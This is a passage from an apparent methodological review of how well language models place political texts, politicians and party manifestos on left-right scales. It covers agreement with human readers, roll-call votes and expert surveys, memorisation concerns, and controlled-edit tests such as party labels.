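The paper's abstract gives 0.578 as the agreement between people and models, but according to the results section, that figure is the agreement among models on the clear cases. The corresponding figure for people and models is 0.424. On these 800 arguments, even the best models matched the majority label only 71% of the time, so the majority often disagreed with labels the models were confident about.

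This stage has little relevance to platforms, which are always political. The second stage is more relevant because it concerns left and right. Robinson and colleagues took 100 arguments that all three people had called political and formed 934 pairs from them. For each pair, three people said which argument was more left-wing and three others said which was more right-wing, with "equal" as an option. In about a third of the pairs, the models had placed both arguments in the same tenth of the scale, so many comparisons were difficult.

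The *Bradley-Terry model* turns such comparisons into positions. It gives each argument $i$ a number $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that people judge it further right than argument $j$ to

$$P(i \text{ further right than } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

Suppose readers judge platform B further right than platform A three times out of four, and platform C further right than B equally often. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a step of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, so C lies 2.2 above A. The model then predicts that readers would judge C further right than A nine times out of ten, even though nobody compared those two. This is why 934 pairs were enough to rank 100 arguments, which have 4,950 possible pairs.

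Robinson and colleagues derived a ranking from each model's scores in the same way and compared it with the human ranking. They used a version of alpha for ordered data, which treats larger differences in rank as larger disagreements. Agreement ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for individual models. Averaging all 22 models gave 0.81, about as good as the best single model. The ranking from the "more left-wing" question and the reversed ranking from the "more right-wing" question agreed at 0.89, a fair guide to the agreement a very good scorer could reach.

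Agreement was higher on pairs where both the people and the group of 12 models were confident. Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 0.86 there, and o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.85. These are the easier comparisons, so the figures don't show whether a scorer can separate two moderate Democrats. But agreement for the group of 12 models fell from 0.80 on all pairs to 0.69 on the confident ones. GPT-4.5 also fell on a second measure, the F1 score for individual pairs, from 0.63 to 0.49. That is about the level of guessing, but it is hard to interpret because a score like that can also arise when nearly all the pairs have the same correct answer.

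The paper concludes that people are better at comparing arguments than at judging them one at a time. Earlier psychological research supports this, but the study is not a clean test because its two stages asked different questions. The first asked whether an argument was political, and the second asked which of two was further right. The 0.89 is also for two rankings that each combine thousands of answers, while the 0.32 is for individual labels. Individual comparisons were noisy too. All three people gave the same answer for only 28% of pairs when asked which was more left-wing, and for 23% when asked which was more right-wing. Random answers would all match for 11% of pairs. A study that had people place the same platforms on a scale and also compare them in pairs would test the conclusion directly.

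### When people read text that models wrote

Politicians wrote the tweets and manifestos, and *Question Time* guests and audiences supplied the arguments, so agreement on those texts may not carry over to text written by a model. A few studies, most of them small, have had people read model-written political text.

The most direct test of whether readers recognise an intended position is in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026). Chalkidis had Claude Opus 4.8 write the kind of requests people type into chatbots, on three policy issues, such as immigration, and three international conflicts. Each request was meant to be neutral or to favour one side. Two people then read 50 generated requests, 50 made from fixed templates with the topic filled in, and 50 from real chat logs, without knowing the source of each. Agreement between the readers and the intended stance, measured by Cohen's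 kappa (another chance-corrected statistic), was 0.97 for generated requests, 0.84 for real ones and 0.69 for templates.

So people recognised the side that the model was told to take almost every time. Three things limit what this means for platforms:

- The readers chose between neutral and two opposing sides. Platforms requested at -2 and -6 would both count as left, and Chalkidis himself notes that his test does not show how forcefully a request expresses its stance.
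- The stance of the real requests had no author's instruction behind it. A model labelled them and Chalkidis corrected the labels by hand, so some of the lower agreement may come from those labels.
- Generated requests were clearer than real ones. This fits the earlier point that tests on generated text can overstate how well a scorer handles real text.

Two model annotators recovered the templates' intended stance with an average kappa of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for two human annotators. The people often took a phrase such as "the severity of climate change" as a sign that the writer thought climate change was severe, though the request was meant to be neutral. A model that is good at guessing a prompt's intended stance may therefore read it differently from an ordinary person.

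In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), ten annotators labelled the ideological perspective of articles that models had been asked to write from a particular perspective. The researchers first replaced words such as "socialism" and "capitalism" with "BLANK", so that the annotators had to rely on argument, tone and emphasis. The annotators identified the intended perspective more often for some models' articles than for others. This masking would suit platforms, because a reader who sees "progressive" in the first line could score the platform without reading its policies.

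Rating text on a scale with several points is closer to scoring platforms. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory rated 100 model responses from -3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right). The average score from three model judges correlated at 0.63 with the volunteers' average rating. The researchers deliberately chose the kind of response on which the model judges agreed least, so this correlation is probably a low estimate.

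How good 0.63 is depends on the reliability of the three volunteers. If single ratings were as reliable as in Le Mens and Gallego's study across both parties (0.55), the average of three would have a reliability of 0.79 and the limit would be 0.89, well above the model judges' result. If the responses were as hard to tell apart as tweets from one party (0.20), the limit would be 0.65, and 0.63 would be close to it. Studies should therefore report the agreement among their raters. *Framing the Narrative* reports it for the model-written answers described in the previous section. Three people rated 200 of those answers and disagreed with one another about as much as the three model judges did.

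### Whether models lean to one side of human ratings

A model's scores can correlate highly with human ratings even when the scores are all too far left or too close to the centre. Several studies have examined where models place texts on a left-right scale, but few had people rate the same texts.

Models place more texts in the middle of the scale than people do. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), models placed between 44% and 67% of texts in the political middle, depending on the rating scale, compared with 19% according to the human labels. The human labels were categories and the models' scores were numbers, so some of the difference could depend on where the researchers drew the boundaries, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The models' greater use of the middle would be a form of the compression that appears in the round trip as a slope below 1.

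*Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) found a similar tendency for summaries that models had written with a requested slant. Most misclassified summaries were labelled centre, and few were assigned to the opposite side. Right-wing summaries were harder to recognise than left-wing ones, perhaps partly because the open-weight models struggled to write right-leaning summaries at all. On 12,000 real news articles, the two best raters, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, used the labels "left" and "right" more often than the others did, so better models may choose the centre label less often.

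Some evidence also suggests that models place neutral text too far to the left. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three model judges scored a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced text, with positive numbers meaning left. The average scores were 50.1, -62.3 and 15.5, respectively. The judges differed very little on the balanced text, so the leftward shift appears to be common to all three. Similarly, in the four printed examples from O'Hagan and Schein, the returned scores were on average 2.5 points to the left of the requested ones.

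A left-leaning score for a supposedly balanced text is an error only if people would call the text balanced. In *PoliticsBench* nobody outside the project judged the balanced text, and Americans often see a slant in what models write. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Across 180,126 evaluations, Democrats and Republicans both saw nearly all the models as slanted towards Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Hall's business school, Stanford GSB, reports that people perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

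This helps answer a question that Rozado's study left open about whether the left-wing lean of models' policy recommendations was in the texts or in the automated labels. Readers of both parties noticed a lean, so at least some of it is probably in the texts. But the texts and models were different from Rozado's, and perceived slant is not the same as distance from the centre of a numerical scale. A model's scores could reflect a real lean and still exaggerate it.

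To test whether models agree with human readers, researchers would need to have people and models score the same texts on the same scale, then compare their average scores as well as measure the correlation.

### Whose readers, and how many

The measured agreement depends on who the readers are. Le Mens and Gallego's participants were Americans with an average age of 40, and Robinson and colleagues recruited people in Britain with some higher education. A British reader may well put an American Democrat's health policy further right than an American would. The volunteers who rated model responses on the seven-point scale belonged to one research laboratory.

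Readers' political views may also affect their scores. Suppose Democrats place a moderate platform at +1 on average and Republicans place it at -3. A panel with 70% Democrats and 30% Republicans would average -0.2, and one with the reverse split would average -1.8. If the same difference applied to every platform, the choice of panel would not change the correlation with a model's scores, but it would shift the estimate of the model's lean by 1.6 points. Reporting results for Democrats and Republicans separately, as the slant study does, avoids this problem.

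An average can also hide disagreement about what left and right mean. If half the readers place a platform for high tariffs at -6 because it protects workers, and half place it at +6 because it puts the nation first, the average is 0. A model that returns 0 matches the average exactly, although no reader gave that score. More ratings would make the average more precise but no more meaningful. Researchers should therefore look at the spread of ratings for each platform.

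Agreement with readers also doesn't show that the readers or the model are judging policy. Le Mens and Gallego tried asking the model how typical a tweet was of the Republican Party and how typical of the Democratic Party. The difference between the two answers agreed with people's left-right ratings about as well as the direct left-right scores did, and slightly better within each party. This may be because typical Republican positions are right-wing. But readers may also rate a tweet partly by how Republican it sounds, and a model that does the same will agree with them.

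The tweet ratings give a rough estimate of how many readers a study of platforms would need. Single ratings within a party have a reliability of 0.20, so by the Spearman-Brown formula, 16 ratings per platform are enough for a reliability of 0.80. Ten requested scores for each of the 18 issues would make 180 platforms and 2,880 ratings, or 96 people rating 30 platforms each. Le Mens and Gallego paid £1,626 for the ratings of their 900 tweets, about 9p per rating, compared with $1.50 for all of GPT-4's scores. At 9p per rating, the platform ratings would cost around £260, and somewhat more in practice because platforms take longer to read than tweets. The readers should also get the list of scored senators that the model is given, since otherwise a -2.5 from a reader and a -2.5 from the model might not refer to the same position.

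## Agreement with votes, donations and party records

Researchers can compare a model's left-right scores for politicians and parties with records that don't depend on language models, such as legislative votes, donations from supporters, and scores from trained coders and country specialists. Agreement with these records is evidence of convergent validity. Generated platforms have no such records, so researchers can run this check only on real politicians and parties, which leaves open how much of the result carries over to generated platforms.

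### Scoring senators by name

O'Hagan and Schein gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the names of the members of the 114th Senate and asked for a left-right score for each. The model scored everyone in a single reply, so that each score could serve as a reference point for the next. Because the order of the names might affect the scores, they repeated the request with the list shuffled. They rescaled each set of scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averaged each senator's results.

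The scores look sensible. The parties' scores do not overlap, Bernie Sanders is furthest left by a clear margin, and the two senators closest to 0 are Joe Manchin and Susan Collins, who sometimes voted with the other party. The table shows how the scores correlated with three older measures.

| Older measure | Source | All senators | Within each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| DW-NOMINATE | Roll-call votes | 0.97 | 0.83 and 0.72 |
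| CFscores | Campaign donations | 0.94 | Lower than for DW-NOMINATE |
| Text-based ideal points | Words in speeches | 0.88 | Lower than for DW-NOMINATE, and lowest among Republicans |

The model's scores account for 69% of the variance in DW-NOMINATE within one party and 52% within the other. The lower figure corresponds to a correlation of 0.72. With about 50 senators in each party, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.83, so the difference between the parties may be due to chance.

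Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) got much the same result with a different method. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, they had a model compare senators two at a time and used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the answers into a scale. The scores correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 overall, and at 0.838 and 0.649 within the parties.

Neither test can show whether a model puts the centre of the scale in the right place, because rescaling removes any constant lean to the left or right and pairwise comparisons give only relative positions.

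### Why correlations across both parties flatter

Suppose two measures agree only on where each party stands. Both place Democrats at -1 on average and Republicans at +1, and each adds independent random noise to each senator's score, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Within a party, the two measures have a correlation of 0, so neither helps predict which of two Democrats the other would place further left.

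Pooling the parties, in a Senate with equal numbers of each, gives each measure a variance of 1 from the gap between the parties and 0.09 from the noise, or 1.09 in total. The measures share only the variance from the gap, so their correlation is 1/1.09, or 0.92.

More generally, if the parties are at $-d$ and $+d$, the spread within each party is $s$ and the within-party correlation is $r_w$, the pooled correlation is

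$$r = \frac{d^2 + r_w s^2}{d^2 + s^2}$$

With the numbers above, raising the within-party correlation from 0 to 0.5 raises the pooled correlation only from 0.92 to 0.96, and a perfect within-party correlation would raise it to 1. The pooled correlation is therefore not very sensitive to how well the scores capture differences among Democrats or among Republicans.

In this example, a column with -1 for every Democrat and +1 for every Republican would correlate at 0.96 with either measure, better than the measures correlate with each other. A model's pooled correlation is therefore impressive only if it is higher than the correlation that party membership alone gives. Studies could easily report this party-only correlation.

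The formula also shows why pooled correlations from different periods are not comparable. Equally good scores produce a higher correlation for a polarised Senate than for one in which the parties overlap. If the parties were at -0.5 and +0.5, with the same spread within each, the correlation would fall from 0.92 to 0.74 with no change in the quality of either measure.

In the Senate test, the correlations of 0.83 and 0.72 show that GPT-3.5 Turbo knew a good deal about differences within the parties. The correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 with the other two measures could have occurred even if it knew very little about those differences.

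### Party manifestos and expert surveys

European party systems offer a different test. They contain many parties, which rarely fall into two neat camps, and specialists have rated most of them. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding*, scored 235 manifestos in 21 languages on six issues. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in the following steps:

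1. Each model read a manifesto and wrote an English summary of 300 to 400 words on its position on one issue.
2. Each model scored all three summaries from 1 to 7, using a written description of every point on the scale, or returned "NA" if the summary contained no clear position.
3. The models repeated the scoring with three example summaries in the prompt, along with the scores that experts had given those parties.
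4. The researchers averaged the 18 resulting scores.

They compared the averages with surveys in which experts had placed the same parties on the same issues. To find out how much agreement to expect, they randomly split each country's experts in one survey into two halves and correlated the halves' average scores.

| Issue | Models and experts | One half of the experts and the other |
|---|---|---|
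| Public services or lower taxes | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Social lifestyle | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Immigration | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| European Union | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Decentralisation | 0.49 | 0.78 |

Benoit and colleagues treat the right-hand column as an upper bound, but the models exceed it on two issues. It isn't a true ceiling because half a panel is noisier than a whole one. For public services and taxes, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.94 for the full panel, so a perfect scorer could reach a correlation of about 0.97. On five issues, the models agreed with the experts roughly as well as a smaller group of experts would have, and still had some room to improve. In their 2026 summary of the study for the *American Journal of Political Science*, Benoit and colleagues claim in a heading that models locate positions "Better Than Experts". The comparison with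 the surveys can't support that claim because it uses the experts as the standard.

The figure for decentralisation was low probably because the experts drew on what they knew of the parties from outside the manifestos. They placed parties all along the scale, from strong support for regional government to strong opposition. The manifestos contained almost no opposition, which the Manifesto Project's human coding confirmed, so the models' scores were close to the content of the texts. Benoit and colleagues found a smaller gap of the same kind for the environment, since few parties campaign openly against protecting it.

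Measures that disagree may both be right if they describe different things. For example, a party that wants a strong central government but avoids the subject in its manifesto has one position in an expert survey and another in the text.

The pattern reverses when models place parties from their names alone. According to Attia and Chudziak, Di Leo and colleagues found in 2025 that these placements tracked expert surveys closely and agreed least with manifesto coding. We would expect this if models given only a name draw on the party's general reputation, which experts also know, rather than on the contents of a particular manifesto.

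Attia and Chudziak also cite a 2025 study by Caliskan and colleagues, in which models' estimates at the ideological extremes were closer to the centre than human coders' scores. Benoit and colleagues also compared the distributions of scores, which can reveal compression that a correlation does not show. On the four issues other than decentralisation and the environment, the models' and experts' scores had similar distributions.

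### When the agreement is weaker

Agreement falls when the quantity is harder to read from a text. Benoit and Laver, in *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro how much importance 246 manifestos gave to the same six issues. The average correlation with expert surveys was 0.43 when the model rated each issue from 1 to 10, 0.48 when its six scores had to add up to 1, and 0.27 when it chose the more important issue from every possible pair. The pairwise method probably did worse because it counts a tiny difference in importance the same as a large one.

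The experts could rate every issue as important. When Benoit and Laver rescaled the experts' ratings so that they also added up to 1, the reported average correlation rose to 0.63 for the 72 manifestos with ratings on all six issues. But the paper also reports the same six correlations as the agreement between the experts and the Manifesto Project's coding, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.

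Agreement is weakest for ordinary social media users. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate X users from -1 (left) to +1 (right), using up to ten recent tweets per user. The ratings had a correlation of 0.129 with an older measure that counts partisan phrases (1,096 users) and 0.089 with another that counts mentions of politicians and news outlets (905 users).

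These numbers are far below 0.97, but the older measures are a poor benchmark here. The users had set up AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for such agents, and many of them tweeted about AI and cryptocurrency. The phrase list counts "equity" and "union" as left-leaning and "freedom" and "based" as right-leaning, so it scores a founder who writes about equity in a start-up as more left-leaning. The other list counts any mention of Elon Musk as right-leaning, whether or not the user admires him.

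The two older measures correlated with each other at only 0.314. If they were equally reliable measures of the same thing, even a perfect scorer would correlate with each of them at no more than about 0.56, the square root of 0.314. The model's ratings fall far short of that limit, so noise in the older measures cannot fully explain the low correlations.

The lack of variation probably explains part of the rest. Most users' tweets contained little politics, and the model's ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.14 on a scale 2 points wide. In the Senate, the two parties are far apart and hardly anyone is between them, so the same scorer could do very well on senators and very badly on these users. Among the 226 users whom both the model and the phrase list placed off-centre, the two agreed on the direction 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

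I would give this result little weight in judging how well models score generated platforms, because a platform is political throughout. It is still a good reason to check the range of positions in a sample before interpreting a correlation, high or low.

### Political actors with no reliable record

Many political actors have never cast a roll-call vote or received an expert rating. Researchers have scored some of them by asking several language models and pooling the answers.

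Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, treats each language model as one fallible member of an expert panel. Nine models from eight laboratories scored 80 parties in the Middle East and North Africa on up to 16 scales from -10 to +10, such as economic policy or attitude to Iran. A scale that does not apply to a party stays blank, because a 0 would make the party look centrist.

The models agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 or 0.87 depending on how the statistic treats distances. Gara cautions that this shows reliability, not validity, since models can share mistakes, and he has not yet checked the scores against human judgments. The first version of his dataset attached 154 of the 961 ratings by OpenAI's GPT to the wrong parties. Correcting them raised the second alpha only from 0.86 to 0.87, so the error had little effect on the agreement statistic.

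The models disagreed most where the question was ambiguous. When asked how a party stood towards the state's founding order just after a revolution, some took that order to be the regime the party had toppled, and others took it to be the one the party now defended. Both readings are reasonable, but averaging the resulting scores would place the party in the middle of the scale, where no model had placed it.

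Federal agencies do not vote either, so Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, compared model scores with a 2014 survey of federal executives. Three models were given all 7,503 pairs of 123 American agencies and had to pick the agency in each pair that people perceive as more liberal. The resulting scores correlated with the survey at between 0.80 and 0.90. The two smaller models, Mistral Small 3 and Phi-4, correlated with each other at 0.92 but with the survey at only 0.80 and 0.82. If the survey is a fair standard, the two models share some errors, which is the risk that Gara describes.

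### Memorised scores and remembered reputations

In all of these comparisons, the model may have recalled a politician's published score or reputation from its training data instead of inferring the position.

DW-NOMINATE scores are public, so a model's training data may well contain them. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's Senate scores do not look like a copy, because the model put Sanders well to the left of everyone else, whereas DW-NOMINATE places Elizabeth Warren to his left. Sanders sometimes votes against Democratic bills because he considers them too timid, and DW-NOMINATE, which uses only votes, cannot distinguish those votes from Republican votes against the same bills.

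Wu, Nagler and colleagues found further evidence against copying when they scored senators on gun control and abortion, for which no comparable scales existed. These scores predicted interest groups' ratings and senators' votes better than general ideology did, and one of those votes took place after the model's training data ended.

Neither argument rules out the possibility that the scores reflect reputation. A model trained on thousands of articles about a senator can place him on gun control and make a good guess at his next vote without being given anything he wrote. That is acceptable for scoring senators, but it is a problem when the aim is to test whether the model can judge a text.

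Benoit and colleagues had a text for the models to judge, so their checks are more relevant to platforms:

- They removed party names and abbreviations from the summaries and had GPT-4o score them again. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99. Just under half of the summaries had contained a name in the first place, but even if all the change fell on those, their correlation would still be about 0.98.
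- They argue that models reciting expert scores would have done well on decentralisation too, when in fact they did badly.
- They asked three models whether they would draw on memorised survey scores. Gemini replied that it would rely on the manifesto. This is worth very little, because a model's description of its own workings is just more generated text.

The name check does not rule out the influence of a party's reputation. The models that wrote the summaries had read the whole manifesto, which normally identifies the party, so they could have drawn on what they remembered about it before anyone removed the name. Benoit and colleagues noticed a similar problem. When a manifesto did not address an issue, GPT-4o tended to infer a position from the manifesto's general ideology, while Claude and Gemini more often just reported that the issue was absent. Of the scores based on GPT-4o's summaries,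 9% were missing, compared with 21% for Claude's.

Benoit and Laver tried to catch such contamination with a control question. They added protection against asteroids to the list of issues because models have learned that it is important but no manifesto would mention it. Gemini gave it zero importance every time. The model therefore did not bring in an unrelated subject, but that is much easier than ignoring what it has learned about a famous party's views on immigration.

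In a small pilot, Gara found that having a model score the same parties from cited documents instead of from memory changed the scores more than switching to a different model did.

### What the scores estimate

The older methods estimate a position from what politicians or their supporters did, whereas a language model learns from a mix of news, punditry, and true and false claims about the same people. This is why O'Hagan and Schein call language models "Zeitgeist machines". As evidence, they cite Wu, Nagler and colleagues, whose scores were closest to perceived ideology, a measure that Daniel Hopkins and Hans Noel built from political activists' comparisons of politicians.

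That finding holds for partial correlations, which measure the relationship between two variables after accounting for others. Perceived ideology had the highest partial correlation, at 0.621, but not the highest ordinary correlation. Most of what the model's scores capture is common to all the measures, and perceived ideology best explains some of the rest.

Wu (2025) divides measures into those based on behaviour, such as votes, and those based on other people's perceptions, and argues that scores obtained by asking a model about names belong in the second group. He also counts CFscores as perception measures, because donors give to candidates they believe are like themselves. The Senate scores did not agree better with CFscores than with DW-NOMINATE, although his classification might suggest that they would. Donations may be a noisier signal, or a senator's reputation may depend more on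 votes than on donors.

The difference matters most for politicians whose reputations do not match their voting records. Senator Jeff Flake of Arizona had one of the most conservative voting records in the 114th Senate, but became widely known for criticising Donald Trump. A model that placed him near the centre would be wrong about his votes but might be right about how the public saw him. A single correlation with DW-NOMINATE cannot show whether the scores measure voting or public perception.

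### Platforms without an author

The Senate correlations are relevant to the round trip mainly because its prompts include a list of scored politicians. If the list puts senators in roughly the right order, a request for a platform at -2.5 refers to the right sort of politician. Even this support is indirect, because the correlations are for GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores, whereas GPT-4 Turbo supplied the list for the platforms. The Senate test also included no texts, so it is not evidence that a model can read a platform and place it on the scale.

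The manifesto study comes much closer to scoring generated platforms, because its models scored short summaries, written by a language model, of a position on one issue. On five of the six issues, the scores agreed well with a benchmark that no model had produced. The main differences are that the summaries came from real manifestos and that each issue had its own scale, with a description of every point. Giving a general left-right score on an issue such as human trafficking, without any description of the points, is harder.

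Expert scores of a real party can differ from scores of its manifesto, because experts can correct for views the manifesto leaves out. A generated platform has no author with private views, so this gap disappears. Votes and donations are therefore the wrong standard for it even in principle, and a score would be wrong if it used a party's reputation to fill in positions the platform leaves out.

Even with the author removed, a model can still rely on memory by giving a platform the score that similar texts usually get. This matters most for platforms that combine positions in unusual ways, such as strict immigration limits with generous welfare spending.

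Researchers could test this with real candidates. CFscores cover many people who ran for Congress and lost, most of them too obscure for a model to have learned much about them in training. They could collect the issue pages from these candidates' campaign websites, remove the names and party labels, have a model score the pages, and correlate the scores with CFscores within each party. A weak correlation would be hard to interpret, because donations are a noisy guide to differences within a party. If the correlation were strong, the model's memory of the candidates and the gap between the parties could explain little of it.

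## Known patterns and controlled edits

Agreement between a model's scores and human ratings, votes or expert surveys is only as informative as those measures are valid. Desai and colleagues warn that researchers who rely on such comparisons alone can carry the conceptual mistakes of older measures into new ones. Some tests need no second measure. If a model's scores capture ideology, they should follow well-established patterns, change when someone edits the ideology of a text, and stay the same when someone edits only something else.

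Let $g(p, s)$ be the score for a text with policies $p$ and other features $s$, such as party names, tone and length. A researcher who reverses a policy and keeps everything else measures

$$g(p', s) - g(p, s)$$

which should not be zero. Rewriting the text without touching the policies gives $g(p, s') - g(p, s)$, which should be zero if the scores have discriminant validity. A scorer that puts every text 2 points too far left makes the same error in both versions, and the subtraction removes it. Edits can therefore reveal what the scores respond to, but not whether 0 is in the right place.

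### Donald Trump's tweets, 2009 to 2016

O'Hagan and Schein tested a known pattern by sampling 100 of Donald Trump's tweets per month from May 2009 to November 2016. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge whether each tweet was ideological, then fitted a smooth curve to the yes-or-no answers. Trump moved from business into politics during those years, so the share of ideological tweets should have risen, and it did. The curve climbs steeply around April 2011 and peaks when he announced his candidacy and again when he won the nomination.

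O'Hagan and Schein link that climb to the White House Correspondents' Dinner on 30 April 2011, where President Obama joked about Trump, who supposedly resolved that night to run for president. A PBS documentary and several magazines have told the story, but O'Hagan and Schein acknowledge that Trump denies it and some journalists doubt it. Because the story is disputed, it is a poor test of the measure. It also can't be evidence that the model judged the tweets correctly if the 2011 rise is used as evidence for the story.

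A smooth curve also cannot tie a change to one evening, because it spreads a sudden jump over the neighbouring months. A simpler explanation is that in the weeks before the dinner, Trump was already openly considering a run for president and questioning whether Obama was born in the United States, which is what many of the jokes were about. His tweets would probably have become more political that spring even if he had skipped the dinner.

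The peaks in 2015 and 2016 are better evidence because nobody disputes the dates. But a count of tweets that mention other politicians would probably peak at the same times. The test also covers only whether a tweet is ideological, not whether it leans left or right.

A more relevant pattern for platforms is that the parties disagree much more about some issues than others. Human trafficking is one of the 18 issues in the round trip. In April 2015, after a dispute over abortion funding, the Senate passed an anti-trafficking bill 99 to 0. Realistic platforms for -7.5 and 7.5 should therefore be closer together on trafficking than on climate, and the regression slope for trafficking should be lower. A slope of 1 for trafficking would suggest that the model invents disagreement or scores the style, even though it would look like a success in the round trip. O'Hagan and Schein report high correlations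 across the parties for all 18 issues, but these don't show whether the slope for trafficking is lower, because a low slope can go with a high correlation.

### Tweets that differ by one number

Neo-Nazis use 1488 as a code. The 14 refers to a white supremacist slogan of fourteen words, and 88 stands for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. O'Hagan and Schein wrote three tweets that each contain a number, which is the number of songs on a playlist for a march, the number of supporters expected at a gathering, or the size of a donation. They put every whole number from 1480 to 1490 into each tweet and had models score each version.

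The other ten numbers are good controls because they have no such meaning. The variation among their scores shows how much the score changes when one arbitrary number replaces another. A model that recognises the code should give 1488 a score outside that range.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores spiked at 1488 for the playlist and the gathering. It placed the donation tweet, which complains about special interests, on the left whatever the number, unless the prompt asked for reasoning before the score, in which case the code affected that score too. GPT-4 often mentioned the code in its explanations but hesitated to count it, since the writer might not have meant it.

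It isn't obvious which model did better. Suppose one such tweet in 1,000 comes from a neo-Nazi, half of neo-Nazis would choose 1488, and everyone else is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 numbers. The probability that a tweet with 1488 comes from a neo-Nazi is then

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.5}{0.001 \times 0.5 + 0.999 \times 0.001} \approx \frac{1}{3}$$

The best guess would move the score about a third of the way to the far right, so a large spike and no change would both be errors. The test shows that the models can detect the code, but without an agreed size for the effect, it can't show that either model's score shifts by the right amount. It also shows that a tiny edit can change a text's political meaning, so researchers need to decide before a test which edits are irrelevant.

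### Stories at the dinner table

Code words make the task easier, so O'Hagan and Schein also wrote stories without any. Kyle, home from college, tells his parents about a new community garden. One parent mutters in exasperation "These people", "These kids" or "I bet you did", and then explains. The parent complains about having to work while others garden, about loud music, about bad planting, or about homeless people who can no longer sleep on the lot. Two parents, three phrases and four explanations make 24 versions.

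GPT-4 reasoned about the parent's beliefs and then scored them from -3 to +3, ten times per story. O'Hagan and Schein write that the average scores matched their own impressions very closely, and that GPT-3.5 Turbo's matched less well. They interpreted the complaint about work as conservative and the complaint about homeless people as left-leaning.

The stories were new, so the model could not have learned their scores in training, and no single word reveals the answer. But the comparison is informal, because the paper reports no scores that its authors recorded before seeing the model's. When the clues are this subtle, a score can easily seem reasonable after the fact. The authors also wrote the stories, so they knew what each explanation was meant to suggest. Having a few dozen readers score the 24 stories blind would be a much stronger test.

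The stories would also work as controlled edits. Each explanation appears in six of them, so averaging its scores over those six removes the effects of the parent and the muttered phrase. The explanation about bad planting should score near 0. Changing "father" to "mother" should make little difference, because the words at the table are the same.

However, American women vote Democratic somewhat more often than men, so a guess about the person's politics could reasonably differ between the parents, even though the words should get the same score. The round trip has the same ambiguity because its scoring prompt asks for the score of "someone who holds the following policy position", which could lead the model to score an imagined person instead of the platform.

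### Party labels

The most careful experiment on party labels is in *LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025). It repeated, with language models, a study by Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer in which ten people judged whether 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos were positive, negative or neutral towards it. Each statement appeared either without a party or with a randomly chosen one, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy".

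Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave all five versions of every statement to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, ten times each. The table shows how a label changed the models' answers compared with no label, in percentage points.

| Label | "Positive" | "Negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 | -10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | -5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | -15.9 | +17.2 |

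The label of the centre-right People's Party had a smaller effect, which was statistically significant in only some analyses. The people in the original study reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party.

These averages understate how much a label can matter, because they include statements so clear that no label would change the answer. The preprint *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) also reports an analysis that accounts for differences between statements, in which the Green label raised the probability of "positive" by 45.6 percentage points, compared with 22 for people. The model's coefficients imply a rise from about 14% to 60% for a typical statement. If scores for platforms behave the same way, labels will matter most for platforms near the centre, where the policies leave the most room for doubt.

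Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect, but the effect did depend on the subject. In a second set of 200 statements, mostly about less divisive issues, the researchers found no systematic difference between party labels. This suggests that a label affects the answer when the model has learned which position that party usually takes on the issue. Democrats and Republicans have well-known positions on climate and drugs, so American platforms are probably closer to the statements where the label had an effect.

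The experiment measured attitudes to immigration in three categories, so we can't convert its effects into points on a left-right scale. Using a party label is sometimes reasonable. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example of a promise to "take care of the situation with the immigrants", which is ambiguous until we know who made it. But a generated platform belongs to no party, so adding "Republican" to it gives no true information about its origin and shouldn't change a score meant to measure its policies.

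### Sources and speakers

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and Chhabra (2025) had GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Mistral label news articles and YouTube videos as liberal, neutral or conservative, with and without the name of the outlet or channel. Adding the name could shift a label towards the source's reputation, particularly for neutral or non-political content, and could introduce bias when the source and the content leaned in different directions.

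Including a source's name can make a model's labels more accurate against a benchmark but less valid as measures of content. One benchmark in that study derives each video's slant from the politics of the Twitter users who share such videos. Channels attract like-minded viewers, so the channel's name is a good clue to the benchmark's label, even for a model that ignores what the video says.

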